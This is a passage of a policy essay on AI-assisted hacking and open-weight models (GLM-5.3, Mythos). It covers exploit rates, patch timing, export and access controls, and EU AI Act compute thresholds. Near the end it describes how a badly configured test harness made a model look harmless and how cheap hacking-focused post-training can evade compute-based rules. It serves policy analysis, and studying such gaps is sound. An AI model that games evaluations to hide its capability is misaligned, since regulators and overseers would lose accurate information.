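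Just Security reports that attackers have exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, and explains that writing exploits took experts a lot of time. If exploits become easier to write, that share could rise. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 known flaws and a 5% rate, attackers exploit 50. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and easier exploit writing raised the rate to 15%, they would exploit 300. Better discovery by defenders therefore won't necessarily reduce attacks if exploits also become easier to write.

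In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe argues that a private agent that helps a little with many tasks could change criminal work more than a brilliant exploit writer, because most of that work doesn't depend on any single difficult task. If he is right, less capable open-weight models matter more than exploit benchmarks suggest. Public evidence on this is also thin, and the best-documented attacker to use DeepSeek as such an agent got further by working manually.

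Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but his main example is biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a weapon might. Software companies, by contrast, can ship some fixes within days. His example is a good reason to judge each danger separately, but it doesn't show that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity.

Over the next year or two, AI will most likely help well-staffed organisations and make those that are slow to update their software easier targets. In the longer run, Brockman expects AI to favour defence. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he hopes they can prove mathematically that a program has certain security properties. Such proofs could remove whole types of flaw from new software, but much of today's software will stay in use for years.

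### How much time the gap buys

AISI treats the months between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to act. How much this time helps depends on how quickly people repair flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every month, 3% are left after five months. If fixing half takes three months, 31% are left, and if it takes a year, 75% are left. In the three-month case, delaying the release by another two weeks reduces the remainder from 31% to 28%. A delay of that length is useful for urgent repairs but not for a general clean-up.

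Only people who can use the closed model get the full benefit. In spring 2026, according to Lawfare, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies. Limiting access reduces the chance of a leak or misuse, but fewer defenders can then use the model in the months before an open-weight model matches it.

For some tasks, closed models may have no useful lead over open-weight ones. Lawfare describes work by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who built a harness that found previously unknown flaws using older commercial and open-weight models. Withholding a new model does little to delay an ability that attackers can already get from an old one with a better harness. It does more to delay complete exploits and long attacks, where the best closed models have had a clearer lead.

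### Whether one country can change what is available

Restricting the release of weights in one country delays the spread of an ability only by that country's lead over developers elsewhere. If American companies were two months ahead of everyone else in open weights, forbidding them to publish would cause a two-month delay. In late 2026 Chinese companies lead on the hacking benchmarks, so the same rule would barely delay access to the strongest hacking abilities. It could matter later if American developers took the lead.

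Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do even less for security. Amodei notes that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would leave the weights available and take a cheap tool away from American defenders. It might serve a different aim, which is to protect companies from models that contain hidden faults or political bias.

Pressure on a developer doesn't necessarily stop its releases. Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* notes that the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its trade blacklist. Zhipu went on to publish GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Amodei hopes chip controls will slow later models by making training harder, and they may, but they can't affect weights that people already have.

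China could make a larger difference, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. If it stopped future releases, the gap would grow until developers elsewhere caught up. But it has reasons to continue, since free models win foreign users. Chinese state media have promoted them to Europe as an alternative to dependence on American AI. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that a leading German technology company is dropping the French developer Mistral in favour of Chinese open models.

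Compulsory testing faces the same limit. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, told critics on X that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Cooperation on cyber tools will be harder, since the two governments use such tools against each other.

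### What the law says about open weights

The EU's AI Act is the most explicit about open weights. It places duties on anyone, including foreign companies, who makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, even by download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

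To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for it. According to LexBlog, the licence must also let people use the model for any purpose, modify it and redistribute it. GLM-5.3-Flash's standard MIT licence appears to meet the licence conditions. It is less clear whether the full GLM-5.3 does, because Z.ai requires a security review of the largest hosting companies.

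The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact equal those of the most advanced ones. Even if the weights are open, the developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't directly forbid publishing the weights, but some, such as preventing theft, make little sense once anyone can download them, so the developer has to do the useful work before release.

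The Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, some of them about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients. If the answers are insufficient, it can test a model itself. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre have also begun testing Chinese open-weight models, which the research centre runs on its own protected servers.

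American policy in 2026 consisted mainly of decisions about particular models. The June order on Fable and Mythos concerned closed models, and the government lifted it for Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. A rule that bars foreign nationals from using a model would in effect also bar its developer from publishing the weights, because anyone abroad could download them. But the order did not apply to open-weight models in general. The proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models would have limited who could use them in the United States, but would not have stopped their developers from publishing them.

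China has considered broader controls. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that in mid-2026 the Commerce Ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to advanced models, both open and closed. In May, a panel of experts had suggested three levels of control. Basic open-source tools would need only registration, advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would either stay unpublished or be offered only within China. Officials had not decided when any rules would start, and the rules might cover only future models. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

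### Training compute and cheap reinforcement learning

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, so a model of its design would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

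Reinforcement learning adds very little to this total. A run like Xiaomi's, with perhaps 750,000 attempts averaging 130,000 tokens, involves about 100 billion tokens. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six. With 40 billion active parameters, the run needs about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the EU's threshold. A developer just below the threshold would probably stay below it after such a run, even if the model had become much better at writing exploits. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training alone, though Z.ai may have used much more compute than in this example.

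The rule for people who modify someone else's model leaves out even more. The Commission's guidelines treat them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 10^25 operations to train, someone could repeat the example run about 100 times before reaching that threshold. Even above the threshold, their duties cover only the changes they made. The Commission set it high so that ordinary companies could adapt models without a heavy legal burden. But for security, the type of training matters more than the amount, and a small run on hacking tasks can be more dangerous than a large one on customer service.

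The Commission's power to designate models by ability can fill part of this gap, because it covers a cheaply trained model that performs like the most advanced ones. But the evidence may arrive after the weights are public. The Commission can then still impose duties on the developer by designating the model, but it can't recall the copies.

If the law is based on test results, a poorly set up test can understate what a model can do. GLM-5.3 looked almost harmless in the Japanese institute's first test because of the harness settings, and a developer that wanted a low score would have little reason to correct such a mistake. A useful test would need good harnesses and worst-case fine-tuning by someone other than the developer, which takes time and money.

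Compute can still help a regulator decide which models are worth that effort. Reinforcement learning works best on a base model that already sometimes succeeds at the task, and such models usually take a lot of compute to train. A regulator could use the compute threshold to select base models, then require new tests after each substantial round of post-training, before the developer releases the weights. Under that rule, GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests even though its base model had not changed.
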